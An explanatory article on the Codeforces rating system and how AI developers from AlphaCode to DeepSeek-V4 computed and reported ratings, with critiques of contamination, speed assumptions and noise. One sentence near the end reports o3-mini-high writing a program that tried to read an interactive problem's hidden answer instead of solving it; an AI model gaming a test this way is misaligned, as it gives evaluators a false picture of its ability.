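# Codeforces ratings as a measure of AI progress in competitive programming

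## What does a Codeforces rating measure?

Codeforces is a website that runs contests in competitive programming, the sport of writing short programs to solve self-contained algorithmic puzzles against the clock. Mike Mirzayanov led the group at Saratov State University that created it, and 175 people entered its first round in February 2010. By the end of 2024, users had registered about 1.7 million accounts. Everyone who competes in its rated contests has a Codeforces rating, which rises when they do better than expected and falls when they do worse. The rating became known outside the sport because AI developers used it to compare their systems with human contestants, from DeepMind's AlphaCode in 2022 to OpenAI's o3 and its successors.

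A Codeforces rating resembles a chess player's Elo rating. Two contestants' ratings predict how likely one is to finish above the other in the same contest. The rating can reflect programming skill only through the order of finish, so it helps to know what determines that order.

### How a round works

A typical round lasts two hours or a little more and has five to nine problems, roughly in order of difficulty. Each problem describes a task, the format of the input and output, and limits on running time and memory (for instance, one second and 256 megabytes). The contestant submits a complete program, and the site runs it on tests that the contestant cannot see. The program must pass every test within the limits, so a correct method that is too slow earns no points. Choosing an efficient algorithm is usually the hard part.

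During the round, the site runs only the pretests, which are part of the hidden test set. The full set runs afterwards, and a contestant whose program passed the pretests but fails the full set loses the points for it. djm03178, a Codeforces user who wrote a tutorial on scoring in 2024, notes that recent pretests have been strong, so most programs that pass them also pass the full set. Contestants in the higher divisions can also submit inputs meant to break each other's programs. They gain 100 points if the program fails on the input and lose 50 if it doesn't.

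In those divisions each problem has a starting value, often 500 points for the easiest, and loses value every minute. According to djm03178, a problem with starting value x, solved t minutes into a contest of d minutes after w failed attempts, earns

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

points, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a two-hour round this takes 4 points a minute off a 1,000-point problem. The original rules on Codeforces work through a case: a contestant who solves that problem after ten minutes, on the third attempt, gets 1,000 − 40 − 100 = 860. However late or clumsy the solution, it keeps at least 30% of the starting value. Failed attempts on a problem that the contestant never solves cost nothing.

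Division 1 rounds are for contestants rated 1900 and above, Division 2 for those rated up to about 2100, Division 3 up to 1600 and Division 4 up to 1400. Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2 and count toward everyone's rating. Divisions 3 and 4 use a simpler scoring system that ranks contestants by the number of problems solved. Ties go to the contestant with the lower penalty, which is the total minutes taken plus ten for each failed attempt on a problem eventually solved.

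Points affect ratings only by determining the contestants' ranks, so winning by 3,000 points has the same effect on a rating as winning by one point.

### From a gap in ratings to a probability

Mike Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, described the basic idea as a generalisation of Elo to contests with many participants. It still starts from pairs. If A has rating RA and B has rating RB, the probability that A finishes above B is

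P = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400)).

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A contestant rated 200 points higher has about a 76% chance, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%; Mirzayanov rounds these to 0.75 and 0.9. Every additional 400 points of lead multiplies the stronger contestant's odds of finishing ahead by ten.

The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess. Course notes from the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain that the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a player class, and Elo chose the scale so that a one-class gap would give the stronger player close to a 75% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 2000 is therefore meaningful only relative to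 other ratings on the same scale.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) prints the formula without the "1 +" in the denominator. As printed, it would give a contestant a probability of 1 of beating an equally rated opponent and a probability above 1 of beating a weaker one. This is presumably a typesetting error, since OpenAI also reports that its procedure recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

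### What changes after a round

Codeforces calculates an expected rank for each contestant, which it calls the seed. It adds up the probabilities that each of the other contestants will finish ahead, then adds 1 because someone with nobody ahead is in first place. Mirzayanov gives an example from a 2015 Division 1 round, in which "tourist" (Gennady Korotkevich) had a rating of 3503 and an expected rank of about 1.7 going in, while "Petr" (Petr Mitrichev) had a rating of 3029 and an expected rank of about 10.7.

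A contestant's expected rank depends on the gaps between ratings, so it can differ from their position in the list of entrants sorted by rating. A user commenting under Mirzayanov's first post on the subject gave the example of a contestant rated 3000, who should almost always come first against people rated 1000 but should expect to finish near the middle against people rated 2999.

The update then takes four steps. Suppose a contestant rated 1800 enters a contest against five people rated 2400, 2000, 1800, 1600 and 1200.

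1. The chances that these five finish ahead are about 0.97, 0.76, 0.50, 0.24 and 0.03. They add up to 2.5, so the expected rank is 3.5.
2. The contestant actually comes second. The site takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual rank, √(3.5 × 2), or about 2.65.
3. It searches for the rating at which the expected rank in this field would have been 2.65. That is about 2030.
4. It moves the old rating halfway there. The contestant gains 115 points and now stands at 1915.

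A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so it favours the better of the two places, and ratings would drift upwards without a correction. Mirzayanov therefore added two. The first shifts everyone's rating change by the same amount so that the changes sum to roughly zero, or slightly less. The second takes up to about ten points off everyone if a group of the highest-rated entrants has gained points overall. Codeforces also checks each recalculation to ensure that an entrant who was rated below a rival before the contest and finished below them does not end up with the higher rating.

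Since 2020, Codeforces has displayed a new account's rating as 0 while using 1400 in its calculations, according to Mirzayanov's announcement of the change. Bonuses of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points over the first six rounds close the gap. Until then, the displayed rating is lower than the one used in the calculations.

### Performance in a single contest

The halfway move makes sense for a contestant who has competed before. For a newcomer, or to judge a single result by itself, a simpler measure is the performance rating, which is the rating at which a contestant's expected rank equals their actual rank.

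Take the same five people and a newcomer who loses to two of them, and so comes third. The chances of finishing behind each of the five must now add up to exactly 2. Trying different values leads to a rating of about 1931, where the five chances are 0.94, 0.60, 0.32, 0.13 and 0.01. A newcomer who loses only to the first gets about 2246. (The contestant in the previous example also came second, and moved from 1800 to 1915, about a quarter of the way to 2246. One good day does not count for much in an official rating.)

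If the newcomer beats all five, the chances of finishing behind them would have to add up to 0. No rating achieves that, because the sum keeps shrinking as the rating rises (it is about 0.035 at 3000) but never reaches 0. The result shows that the newcomer is probably well above 2400, but it sets no upper limit, which would require a loss to somebody in this contest or another.

Official ratings avoid the infinity because step 2 averages the first place with an expected rank that is always a little above 1, but they would keep rising for someone who never lost. For a contestant far above the field, each win halves the small amount by which the expected rank exceeds 1. That corresponds to a step of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, and the site awards half of it. The contestant would gain about 60 points a round before the corrections, so their rating would depend more on how many rounds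 they had won than on how good they were.

In the field of five, finishing one place higher raises the estimate by 315 points, from 1931 to 2246. One place matters much less in a larger field. With ten people at each of the five ratings, a newcomer who loses to 20 of the 50 again gets 1931, and one who loses to 19 gets about 1958, which is 27 points more. The estimate is still rough near the top because so few opponents are left to separate one place from the next. Second and third place in the field of 50 are about 135 points apart.

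*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on past Codeforces contests, calculates ratings this way. Its printed equation sets the place equal to the sum of the chances and leaves out the extra 1. With thousands of contestants, the omission hardly matters in the middle of the table, but it does at the very top, where a winner would receive the finite rating that belongs to second place.

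### Problem ratings, titles and percentiles

Problems are rated on the same scale as contestants. Mirzayanov defines a problem's rating so that a contestant with the same rating has about a 50% chance of solving it in a typical round. The chance rises to about 75% if the problem is rated 200 points below the contestant, and to about 90% if it is rated 400 points below. The average problem rating in the mid-2024 contests that Quan and colleagues collected was 2533 in Division 1, 1779 in Division 2, 1436 in Division 3 and 1276 in Division 4.

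Problem ratings are less reliable than they look because they are based on what people did under contest conditions. Mirzayanov acknowledged in 2020 that the hardest Division 3 problems often had inflated ratings. Strong contestants who had entered unofficially skipped them, and the formula counted a skipped problem as one they could not solve. He changed the formula, and users replied with a long list of other oddities, including a problem rated 3700 that nobody had solved during its contest but about 130 people had solved since. A problem can get a very high rating because it is hard or because it came last in a round where everyone ran out of time.

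Codeforces also assigns titles to rating ranges. The table shows the main titles alongside the distribution of human ratings that Quan and colleagues compiled from public profiles in November 2024.

| Title | Lowest rating | Approximate share of users below it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 1200 | 59% |
| Specialist | 1400 | 77% |
| Expert | 1600 | 90% |
| Candidate Master | 1900 | 97% |
| Master | 2100 | between 98% and 99% |
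| International Master | 2300 | over 99% |
| Grandmaster | 2400 | over 99% |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 | over 99% |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 | over 99% |

The median rating in that distribution was 1073, the 90th percentile was 1603, the 99th was 2157 and the highest rating was 4009. The top one per cent of users therefore span more than 1,800 points, a wider range than the other 99 per cent, so percentiles are nearly useless for telling strong contestants apart. The top-ranked users also change over time. Around April 2026, "Benq" led with 3792, and the tenth-placed user had 3413.

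A percentile also depends on which users are counted. In the table from Quan and colleagues, the lowest tenth of users have ratings between 348 and 383. Under the rules for new accounts, someone who enters one round and loses 130 points has a displayed rating of 370, so this group probably consists largely of people who tried the site once and did badly. Excluding them lowers everyone else's percentile. OpenAI's paper uses the site's leaderboard of active participants and places a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while the table from Quan and colleagues places 806 at the 31st. The difference is smaller at higher ratings. OpenAI's paper places 1673 at the 89th percentile, and the table places 1678 at the 93rd.

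Neither group is a representative sample of programmers. People come to Codeforces because they enjoy this kind of puzzle or are training for olympiads or job interviews, and plenty of experienced software engineers have never entered a round. Contestants can also opt out of a round after reading the problems, because anyone who registers but submits nothing keeps their old rating. djm03178 mentions looking at the harder problems first as a workable strategy for this reason. Someone with a rating at the 90th percentile outranks nine in ten of the people who chose to compete, most of whom have practised at least a little.

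## How have AI models been given ratings, and what did they score?

Developers have mostly rated their models on past contests. In a simulated contest, a model attempts the problems from one round, and the developer calculates how many points its programs would have earned and where that score would have ranked among the human results. The developer then converts that rank into a rating, using either Codeforces's own rating update or something close to the performance rating.

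Two parts of rating a model have no obvious human equivalent. A contestant writes one program at a time, whereas a model can write thousands (developers call each one a sample) and use software to pick the few worth submitting. Problems are also worth fewer points with each passing minute, and a model's speed depends largely on how many chips its developer gives it. Developers have handled sampling and timing in different ways, and their choices can change a rating by hundreds of points.

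### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested DeepMind's system on all ten Codeforces contests between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. For each problem, AlphaCode kept generating programs and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then ran the remaining programs on extra inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. Correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones tend to differ, so programs in a large group are more likely to be correct. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten per problem.

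To set the submission times, the team simulated running 7,500 of Google's AI chips throughout a two-hour contest. The first submission on a problem came after 12 minutes, five more after an hour and the rest after 108 minutes, or sooner if enough programs had passed the example tests. Grouping the programs added two minutes to each batch. The team sent the chosen programs to Codeforces after the contests ended, so they were checked against the site's hidden tests.

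Over three runs, AlphaCode's average place was in the top 54.3%, meaning that 54.3% of contestants did better. The same solutions would have put it in the top 48.4% with no time penalty and the top 77.2% with the maximum penalty, a difference of nearly 29 percentage points that depends on its assumed speed. The 54.3% estimate is near the favourable end of this range because people also tend to submit early, especially on easy problems.

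Results varied widely around the average, from the top 20.9% in one contest to the top 73.9% in another. In its best contest, AlphaCode solved only two problems, rated 800 and 1100. Li and colleagues lifted the submission limit in the second and third runs, which improved the average ranking to the top 48.8%. But AlphaCode used 28.8 submissions for each problem solved without the limit, compared with 2.4 under it. The hardest problem it solved was rated 1800, in one of these unlimited runs, after 91 failed attempts. The hardest it solved within ten submissions was rated 1700.

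To rate AlphaCode, the team applied the Codeforces rating updates for the ten contests in order, as if it had entered each one. Its rating averaged 1238 across the three runs. The team's version of the rating formula reproduced human contestants' ratings to within 15 points.

AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months, although it ranked only in the top 54.3% within contests. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants compete more often, so the field in any one contest is stronger than the full list of users. If 100 stronger users entered every round and 255 weaker users each entered one round in three, a typical round would have 100 people ahead of AlphaCode and 85 behind. AlphaCode would then be in the top 54% of that round but the top 28% of all 355 users.

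Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on the company's Gemini Pro model. It was tested on 77 problems from 12 contests, all Division 2 or combined rounds with more than 8,000 participants each. The system generated a million samples per problem, filtered them, grouped the remaining programs, and kept the ten largest groups. A second model estimated how likely each program was to be correct and chose the best from each group. AlphaCode 2 submitted these one at a time until one passed. To calculate the time penalty, Google DeepMind assumed that the system worked through the problems in order of difficulty and finished sampling for the last one at the two-hour mark.

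AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. It needed about 100 samples per problem to match the original's performance with a million. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants, compared with 46% for the original, which placed it between the Expert and Candidate Master titles, but did not give it a rating. These are percentages of the people in a contest, so the 85% is not comparable with AlphaCode's 72%, which is a percentage of active users, or with the leaderboard percentiles that OpenAI published later.

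### From GPT-4o to o1-ioi

OpenAI tested its models on harder contests, the Division 1 and combined rounds of December 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length first, was rated 808. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The early version, o1-preview, reached 1258, and o1 reached 1673. Part of OpenAI's September 2024 announcement, reposted by the Codeforces user sberens, gives the submission limit as ten.

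OpenAI built another system, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on programming problems to prepare it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a rating of 1807 for o1-ioi with the extra training alone. The rating rose to 2092 when OpenAI discarded every program that failed the example tests. It reached 2214 with the full selection procedure, which resembled AlphaCode's grouping but added a learned scoring function and penalties for failing tests the model had written.

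All three ratings are for the same trained model, o1-ioi. Selecting better from the programs it generated raised its rating by 407 points, almost as much as the 415-point difference between o1-preview and o1. A rating for o1-ioi is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which selection procedure was used.

### How OpenAI rated o3

OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024. The paper that followed in February 2025 gives 2724 for an early version of the model and explains the method in more detail than most developers have.

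1. OpenAI chose 12 Division 1 and combined contests, held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, after the cut-off for o3's training data. It also searched for signs of contamination, meaning test problems or their solutions among the training data. It left out one contest because a problem in it was inconvenient to grade.
2. The model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem.
3. A learned scoring function ranked the programs and chose ten to submit.
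4. OpenAI ran these ten against the full set of tests and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. This is slightly more generous than the pretest results that people get during a round, but OpenAI considers the effect small, partly because o3 rarely needed many attempts.
5. For each solved problem, o3 received the median score of the people who had solved it with the same number of failed attempts. In effect, the model worked at the speed of a typical successful human. OpenAI says that using o3's real thinking time, with enough chips to run all the samples at once, would have produced a higher rating.
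6. The total score gave o3 a place in each contest, and OpenAI then found the single rating that best explained all 12 places.

The last step is a maximum-likelihood estimate. For any trial rating R, the Elo formula gives the probability Pᵢ(R) that the model finishes above contestant i. Multiply these probabilities for everyone the model beat, and multiply in 1 − Pᵢ(R) for everyone who beat it. The estimate is the R that makes the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero leaves a simple condition:

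the sum of Pᵢ(R) over all contestants = the number of contestants the model beat.

For a single contest, this is exactly the performance rating. With 12 contests, the same R applies to all of them, so a better result than R predicts in one contest can offset a worse one in another. OpenAI averages the results so that contests with more participants do not count more.

The 12 contests contained 102 problems, counting the easier and harder versions of a problem separately, and o3 solved 73. Calculations from OpenAI's table show that submitting ten randomly chosen programs per problem, instead of using the ranking in step 3, would have solved about 62 on average. At least one sampled program was correct for 79 problems, so the ranking missed only six that o3 could have solved. On problem 1916E, for example, which is rated 2300, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would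 have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

OpenAI presents o3 as a system that doesn't use the hand-designed strategies of o1-ioi, and o3 did develop some strategies of its own. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program for a problem and compared the outputs with those of its faster solution. However, o3 earned its rating of 2724 with more than a thousand samples per problem and a learned ranking, rather than with a single answer.

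Its results also didn't follow the difficulty scale as a human's would. The model solved problem 1984H, rated 3300, on its fourth submission, and 138 of its programs for that problem were correct. It failed on 1943B, rated 2000, for which only one of its programs was correct. By the definition of problem ratings, a person rated 2724 would have about a 3% chance of solving the first and a 98% chance of solving the second. The model's overall rating summarises how o3 placed over whole contests and is a poor guide to which problems it could solve.

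OpenAI estimated that o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active participants. The best human competitors were still well ahead, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

### Ratings reported in 2026

In February 2026 Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model had a rating of 3455, higher than the 3413 of the tenth-placed human around April 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the model had a single attempt at each of 222 problems, which were all those from Codeforces contests between April and October 2025 that the independent site clist.by rated above 1500. The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) pointed out that Google listed the result as "No tools", so the model, unlike o3, could not run its code to check it.

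A single attempt without tools is a much stricter condition than ten submissions chosen from 1,162 samples. But Google DeepMind does not explain how it converted solved problems into a rating or whether speed counted. The test set omits the easy problems, so calculating a full contest score requires assumptions about them. If Deep Think's 3455 and o3's 2724 were comparable, the formula would give Deep Think a 98.5% chance of finishing ahead of o3. The procedures differ too much for that percentage to mean much, but they probably don't account for the whole 731-point gap.

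The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a fuller method for its V4 models, whose preview release SemiAnalysis dates to 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a test on 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs per problem. DeepSeek drew ten of these at random, in random order, and judged them with tests written by its own experts. It followed OpenAI in using the median human score to account for the time penalty. It then calculated an expected rating for each contest over all possible draws and averaged the 14 results.

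Random drawing removes the help o3 got from its ranking. The averaging also differs. OpenAI fitted one rating to all its contests, whereas averaging separate contest ratings gives more weight to very high finishes, because a difference of one place near the top can change a contest rating by over a hundred points.

The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3206 at its maximum reasoning setting, which DeepSeek placed 23rd among human contestants. Reducing the reasoning by one setting lowered its score by 287 points, to 2919. The same change lowered the smaller V4-Flash's score from 3052 to 2816. On this internal benchmark, DeepSeek listed 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It described V4 as the first open model to match a closed one in competitive programming.

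In September 2026 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 3471 for a newer model, 16 points above Deep Think. Even if the two tests had been identical, a 16-point lead would mean a 52% chance of finishing ahead. DeepSeek describes its test only as an internal benchmark. The same table lists V4-Pro at 3348, up 142 points from the earlier report. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had released an official version of V4-Pro in August, so an improved model may account for the rise, but a change in the test could also have contributed.

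Google and DeepSeek were still publishing Codeforces ratings in 2026, but other developers did so less consistently. In February, Google DeepMind found no self-reported Codeforces results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so it ran the test itself through the companies' APIs. It omitted GPT-5.2 at its highest setting because the connection kept timing out. DeepSeek's September table has no Codeforces entry for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. These gaps leave readers without a common test of the leading models, though they don't mean that the developers have stopped using the benchmark.

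Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Elo Lies* that direct comparisons of such ratings are unreliable unless developers standardise and disclose their test settings. The table gives the main settings for each rating and the date the developer first reported it.

| Model | Date | Rating | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | 1238 | 10 contests; continuous sampling; 10 submissions; time simulated for 7,500 chips |
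| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | None given (85th percentile of entrants) | 12 contests; 1 million samples; 10 submissions; sampling assumed to take the full two hours |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 808 | Division 1 contests; 10 submissions |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | Division 1 contests; 10 submissions |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | Division 1 contests; 10 submissions |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 1807 | Division 1 contests; 10 submissions |
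| o1-ioi with example-test filter | February 2025 | 2092 | As above, without programs that failed the example tests |
| o1-ioi with full selection | February 2025 | 2214 | As above, with grouping and learned scoring |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2727 (2724 in February 2025) | For the 2724: 12 contests; 1,162 samples; learned ranking; 10 submissions; median human score for time |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 3455 | 222 problems rated above 1500 by clist.by; one attempt; no tools; treatment of time not stated |
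| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 3206 | 14 contests; 32 samples; 10 random submissions; median human score for time |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 3168 | DeepSeek's internal benchmark |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 3052 | DeepSeek's internal benchmark |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3471 | DeepSeek's internal benchmark; details not stated |

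## How far can a rating from simulated contests be trusted?

Codeforces publishes contestants' programs after each round, so a model that attempts an old contest may have trained on the answers. The developer also decides how many attempts the model gets and what solving speed to assume. Even with sensible choices, a dozen contests are a small sample for estimating a rating.

### Contamination

The clearest evidence of contamination concerns GPT-4. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported on Twitter that it had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, also published in 2023, reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. GPT-4's training data ended that month. Given only a problem's title, the model could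 also supply a link to the contest, which it must have memorised because it had no internet access.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, ran a much larger test on 8,116 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them from after the cut-off. GPT-4 wrote one program for each problem, and the team recorded the share of test cases it passed. They also counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem. Before the cut-off, each unit increase in the logarithm of that count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test, after adjusting for difficulty. After the cut-off, the association disappeared. It should have continued if frequently mentioned problems were simply easier for a model.

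These tests showed that GPT-4 had memorised old problems, but they did not discredit its official Codeforces result. According to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI had tested it on recent problems, and it did very poorly. The drop in performance on newer problems also varied by website. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark that sorts problems by release date, found that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek coding model did worse on problems released after their training cut-offs, but mainly on those from LeetCode, an interview-practice site. Their results on problems from other sites were fairly steady.

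Google DeepMind publicised AlphaCode 2's solution to a problem rated 3200. Horace He found that the next-hardest problem it had solved was rated only 2200, and suspected that the harder problem had leaked into the training data. Rémi Leblond, who worked on AlphaCode 2, replied that the team had searched the main training data for the problem, its solutions and its tutorial and found nothing. He added that the data for later training ended well before the contest, and that the system's success rate per sample was several orders of magnitude lower on this problem than on problems from its training set. This is good evidence against memorisation, but nobody outside Google could check it.

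The simplest way to avoid testing a model on problems it has trained on is to use only problems published after its training cut-off. However, some of the training data may be later than the stated cut-off. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of later data. A model with web access can also look up a solution, whatever its cut-off. The training data may still include older problems that depend on nearly the same idea as a test problem, although human contestants practise on such problems too.

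A drop in results on newer problems may have causes other than contamination. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the rating of o4-mini-high, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of recent contests. They suggest that organisers had started choosing problems that are difficult for AI models, to limit cheating.

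Developers can also search the training data for the test problems. For GPT-4's exam results, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and looked for exact matches. As AI Snake Oil points out, this would miss a question with the names and numbers changed. For o3, OpenAI compared embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), so it could also find reworded problems. But there is no objective threshold for when two problems are too similar, and searches can miss a solution posted without the problem statement.

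o3's test had both protections, so contamination probably explains little of its 2724. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's account of its training data. In December 2024, the Codeforces user di_z asked whether o3's problems were new and proposed letting OpenAI's models enter live contests, where the problems are new to everyone.

### Speed

Google DeepMind did not publish a rating for AlphaCode 2, but Horace He, who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, calculated one from the public accounts the system had used to submit its programs. For each contest, he recorded which problems it had solved and after how many failed attempts, calculated the score and looked up the corresponding rating. Over 11 of the 12 contests, this gave about 1630.

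In Codeforces Round 880, the same method gave AlphaCode 2 a performance rating of 2196, although contestants rated as low as 1640 solved the same problems. Most of the 556-point difference came from solving easy problems quickly. The choice of contests also looked odd. Codeforces declared one of them unrated halfway through, which probably led many contestants to leave, and Google DeepMind skipped at least one contest held between two that it used.

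A year later, before OpenAI had published its method, raoxj asked whether speed could also explain o3's 2727 (*Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, 2024). Someone rated 2700 who solves a problem rated 2700 usually does so in the second half of the contest, for less than 60% of the problem's starting value. A model that solves easier problems almost instantly gets nearly full points for each, so it can match that person's score without solving the hard one.

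To see how much this could matter, raoxj took eight recent Division 1 and combined rounds and found the score in each that matched a performance rating of about 2727. The calculation assumed that a model solved the problems in order, on the first attempt and within a minute. In Division 1 Round 990, the model would need to solve the first two problems and have an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated 2100. In the seven rounds that had problem ratings, the hardest problem needed was rated between 2100 and 2500. Adding one failed attempt per problem raised the required chances by 10 to 15 percentage points but did not require solving any additional problems.

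The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI had given o3 median human scores rather than scoring its solutions as instant submissions. The problem-by-problem results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also show that o3 could solve problems at this level. It solved 11 of the 35 problems rated 2700 or higher, spread over nine of the 12 contests, and 62 of the 67 easier ones. By the definition of problem ratings, a person rated 2724 would be expected to solve about six of the 35 harder problems.

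o3 still had one advantage that the median score does not remove. It could work on every problem at once, whereas a person who spends an hour on one problem has an hour less for the others. The adjustment lowers the points for each problem o3 solved, but not the number of problems it had time to solve.

### Rating a model by the problems it solves

*LiveCodeBench Pro* estimates a model's rating from its results on individual problems instead of contest scores. It treats each problem as an opponent, using the problem's rating in the Elo formula to calculate the chance that the model will solve it. The estimated rating is the one that best fits the model's successes and failures, adjusted slightly towards a typical value so that a small number of results doesn't produce an extreme rating. Without that adjustment, it is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual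 number.

An estimated rating accounts for problem difficulty, which a simple success rate does not. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that called for "two pointers", a basic technique for scanning a list, and 37% of those that called for a segment tree, a more advanced data structure. The segment-tree problems were harder, with an average difficulty rating of 2629 compared with 1777. The model's estimated rating was therefore higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

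Applying the formula without the pull to OpenAI's results for o3 gives a rating of about 2830, with a standard error of about 70 points because there were only 102 problems. OpenAI's own rating of 2724 is within two standard errors of that, even though the formula ignores speed. This is further evidence that fast submissions did not inflate o3's rating, although o3 still had ten submissions per problem.

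*LiveCodeBench Pro* says that its method removes the effect of speed, and estimates that assuming instant submissions adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. But problem ratings reflect the time pressure on human contestants, so a model with no time limit on the last problem still benefits.

By 25 April 2025, the benchmark had 584 problems from Codeforces and other major competitions, collected during the contests before solutions appeared online. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. The table shows results with one attempt and no tools, alongside ratings that developers reported from tests under their own conditions.

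| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Benchmark rating | Developer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 | 2719 (o4-mini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 | Not compared |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 | Not compared |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 | 2029, later 1530 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 | 808 |

The zeros in the "hard" column are not very surprising, because a person rated 2116 would have only about a 0.3% chance of solving a problem rated 3100. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had already solved three of 22 problems rated above 3000, though with many more samples. The tested models also predate the ones that developers rated above 3000 in 2026.

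The models' results also varied more by problem type than humans' did. Models did best on problems that reward knowledge of standard techniques or methodical derivation. On segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming, o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level. Most models were rated below 1500 on game theory and other problems that depend on spotting an unexpected property. They also struggled with interactive problems, in which the program must query the judge. On one of these, o3-mini-high wrote a program that tried to read the hidden answer instead of working it out.

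The table shows a 603-point difference for o4-mini. *LiveCodeBench Pro* tested how much of it came from the number of attempts, using the medium reasoning setting because more than three attempts at the high setting would have cost too much. The rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. That left a gap of nearly 400 points, which *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributed mainly to tools. With a terminal, a model can fix code that doesn't compile and check its own solutions, as o3 did.

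Tools probably help, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. With one attempt, the high setting scored 323 points more than the medium setting. If OpenAI obtained 2719 at the high setting, extra reasoning could account for much of the remaining gap.

### Noise

According to *When Elo Lies*, DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1 and later listed the same version at 1530. A gap that large between two contestants would give the higher-rated one a 95% chance of finishing ahead. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the test, possibly from a different choice of contests.

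*When Elo Lies* measured how much such choices matter for five models. Its benchmark contains 37 contests from February to September 2025, but the experiments used eight, two from each division.

The first experiment varied submission order. If a model writes several programs for a problem, submitting the correct one first avoids the penalty for failed attempts. The largest rating change from moving the correct program from first to last was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in a Division 2 round. Typical changes were much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

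The choice of division made a larger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, where the problems are easier. One possible reason is that most contestants solve the easy problems, so missing one can drop a model hundreds of places. Division 4 ratings also seem to have had a ceiling. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 both scored exactly 1500.5 there, while Kimi K2 scored 2388.5 in Division 1. Both models probably finished at or near the top in Division 4, and a contest among people rated below about 1400 can't show that a model belongs at 2400.

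Problem-based ratings avoid that ceiling, but they also vary by division. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, ten models averaged 1422 on Division 4 problems and 1111 on combined rounds. The developer's choice of contests therefore affects the rating under either method, and the easiest division can produce the lowest rating or one of the highest.

Repeating the same test also changed the results. MiniMax-M2's rating averaged 1832 across the eight contests in its first run and 1483 in its third, a difference of 349 points, while Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. The largest swings came from contests where a model solved almost nothing. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1348 points, enough to move an eight-contest average by about 169.

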